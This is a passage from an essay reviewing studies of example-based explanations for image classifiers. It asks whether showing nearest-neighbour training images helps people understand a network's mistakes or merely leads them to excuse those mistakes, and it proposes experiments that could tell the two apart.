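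They may also have improved without learning much about the classifier. Glasgow and colleagues report that the group did better when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's answer. A participant who guessed the most common class among the four neighbours would get the same result. Still, people who saw neighbours wrote more comments about the classifier, which suggests that at least some of them were looking for a pattern in its behaviour.

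The last column is more worrying because it shows that people who had classified almost every photograph correctly got about 7% wrong once they saw the neighbours. These were ordinary photographs of sport, which take no expertise to classify. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had started to see the images as the machine does.

The same pictures therefore helped people predict the program's answer but made them worse at judging the correct class. The second effect may differ in size in other settings, because Glasgow and colleagues chose photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class. The neighbours also came from a two-dimensional map of the network's features and did not have to share the predicted class. But a misread digit in a twin system is an extreme case of misleading neighbours, because all three belong to the wrong class.

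### Accepting errors in other tasks

Studies of reliance test whether people follow a program's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes two such experiments from 2023 that used examples. In one, users predicted people's incomes. When the AI was correct, users who saw examples were more accurate than users with no AI assistance, though this gain may come from the correct advice rather than the examples. In the other, on stock trading, users relied too much on the AI when it was confident but wrong, and did so more with examples than with explanations based on features or rules.

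Tests of an insulin-advice app for diabetics, which Delaney and colleagues also review, gave similar results. People predicted test cases no better with examples than with no explanation, and they followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. Delaney and colleagues worry that explanations can make users more satisfied with a system without giving them any insight into how it works.

More recent papers make the same criticism of explanations in general. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that written explanations cause over-reliance when they support the AI's answer, because people believe a plausible text without checking its logic. Neighbours that all carry the predicted label also support the AI's answer, but people may not read pictures the way they read arguments.

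*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can make people worse at detecting errors. It also describes a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI with explanations. That figure combines the effects of the bad advice and the explanations, so the explanations may not have lowered accuracy themselves, but they did not make the clinicians aware of the bias.

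Some new work replaces the participants with language models. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), a model playing a participant in a study of census data receives the AI's prediction for a person, along with two nearest neighbours, their labels, and the AI's prediction for each. It must then decide what the person's real label is. This is a better question than how correct a prediction seems, because researchers can check the answer. But a language model's choices are evidence about human viewers only if people make the same choices, and people might well react differently to pictures of digits.

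Most of the studies on digits also include far more mistakes than a good MNIST network would make. Mistakes made up 43% of the items in Ford and Keane's first study and half of those in the second. People who see mistakes this often are probably watching for more. In ordinary use, they would have less reason to doubt the neighbours.

### Why ratings cannot settle it

Three people who see the misread "6" with its neighbours might each rate the answer "0" as a 2, when they would have given it a 1 without the neighbours, but for different reasons. Anna has worked out that the training set contains cursive zeros and that the network confuses them with sixes. Ben has noticed only that three pictures have the same label as the network's answer. Carla wonders whether the writer meant a zero after all, which is reasonable because some of a good network's apparent mistakes are due to wrong test labels.

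Anna learned something from the neighbours, Ben excused the mistake because of them, and Carla saw them as a reason to check the query's label. All three gave the same rating. Asking how reasonable the answer was would not help much, because Anna and Ben would both say it was fairly reasonable.

The evidence leans towards the excuse reading, though not heavily. People rated wrong answers as more correct, judged mistakes more harshly when the examples were further from the query, and misclassified familiar photographs when neighbours were on the screen. Keane and colleagues, who helped to develop the twin systems, say that explanations by similar cases tend to "merely justify the status quo". The evidence against the excuse reading is that predictions were better in the baseball study and ratings of understanding were higher for the drawings. The excuse is mild with familiar digits. It could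 be much more serious with images that viewers can't read for themselves, but nobody seems to have compared neighbours with no neighbours for such images.

### Tasks that could decide it

A small change to the rating experiments would help test whether higher ratings reflect understanding. Some viewers would see the real neighbours of a digit misread as a zero, and others would see zeros that look just as much like the digit but that the network places far from it. If both sets raised the ratings equally, the effect would not depend on the explanation being true, and would be hard to call understanding.

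Other tasks would test understanding directly, provided that the researchers know the right answers in advance:

| Task | If neighbours give understanding | If they only excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the network's output for new digits | People who studied neighbours earlier predict more of its mistakes | They do no better than people who never saw any |
| Find the wrong label | People flag mislabelled sixes and leave cursive zeros alone | They flag both or neither |
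| Choose the right repair | Their choices change with the cause of the mistake | They make the same choice whatever the cause |

In the prediction task, the neighbours must disappear before the test begins, or people could infer the network's answer from the neighbours' labels. Half of the test digits should also be ones that the network misclassifies, so that people can't score well by assuming the network is always right, as they could in the baseball study.

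For the label task, researchers would put wrong labels into the training set before training the network, then show people a mixture of mislabelled sixes and genuine cursive zeros and count both correct flags and false alarms. A group that flags 70% of the mislabelled sixes has learned something if it flags only 20% of the cursive zeros, but if it flags 65% of them, it is mostly reacting to odd handwriting. Perfect scores are impossible because some of these sixes and zeros look alike, so the group's results are best compared with those of people who see the same digits and labels but not the query or the network's answer.

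Choosing a repair is the hardest task and the closest to what a developer needs. Researchers could create mistakes with four known causes: mislabelled sixes in the training set, too few sixes of a certain style, overlapping features, and a wrong label on the query itself. They would confirm each cause by making the matching repair, retraining the network if needed, and checking that the mistake usually disappears. Participants would then choose among relabelling training images, collecting more sixes, changing the network and correcting the test label. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time. People who see three neighbours labelled "0" may well choose relabelling nearly every time, whatever the cause.
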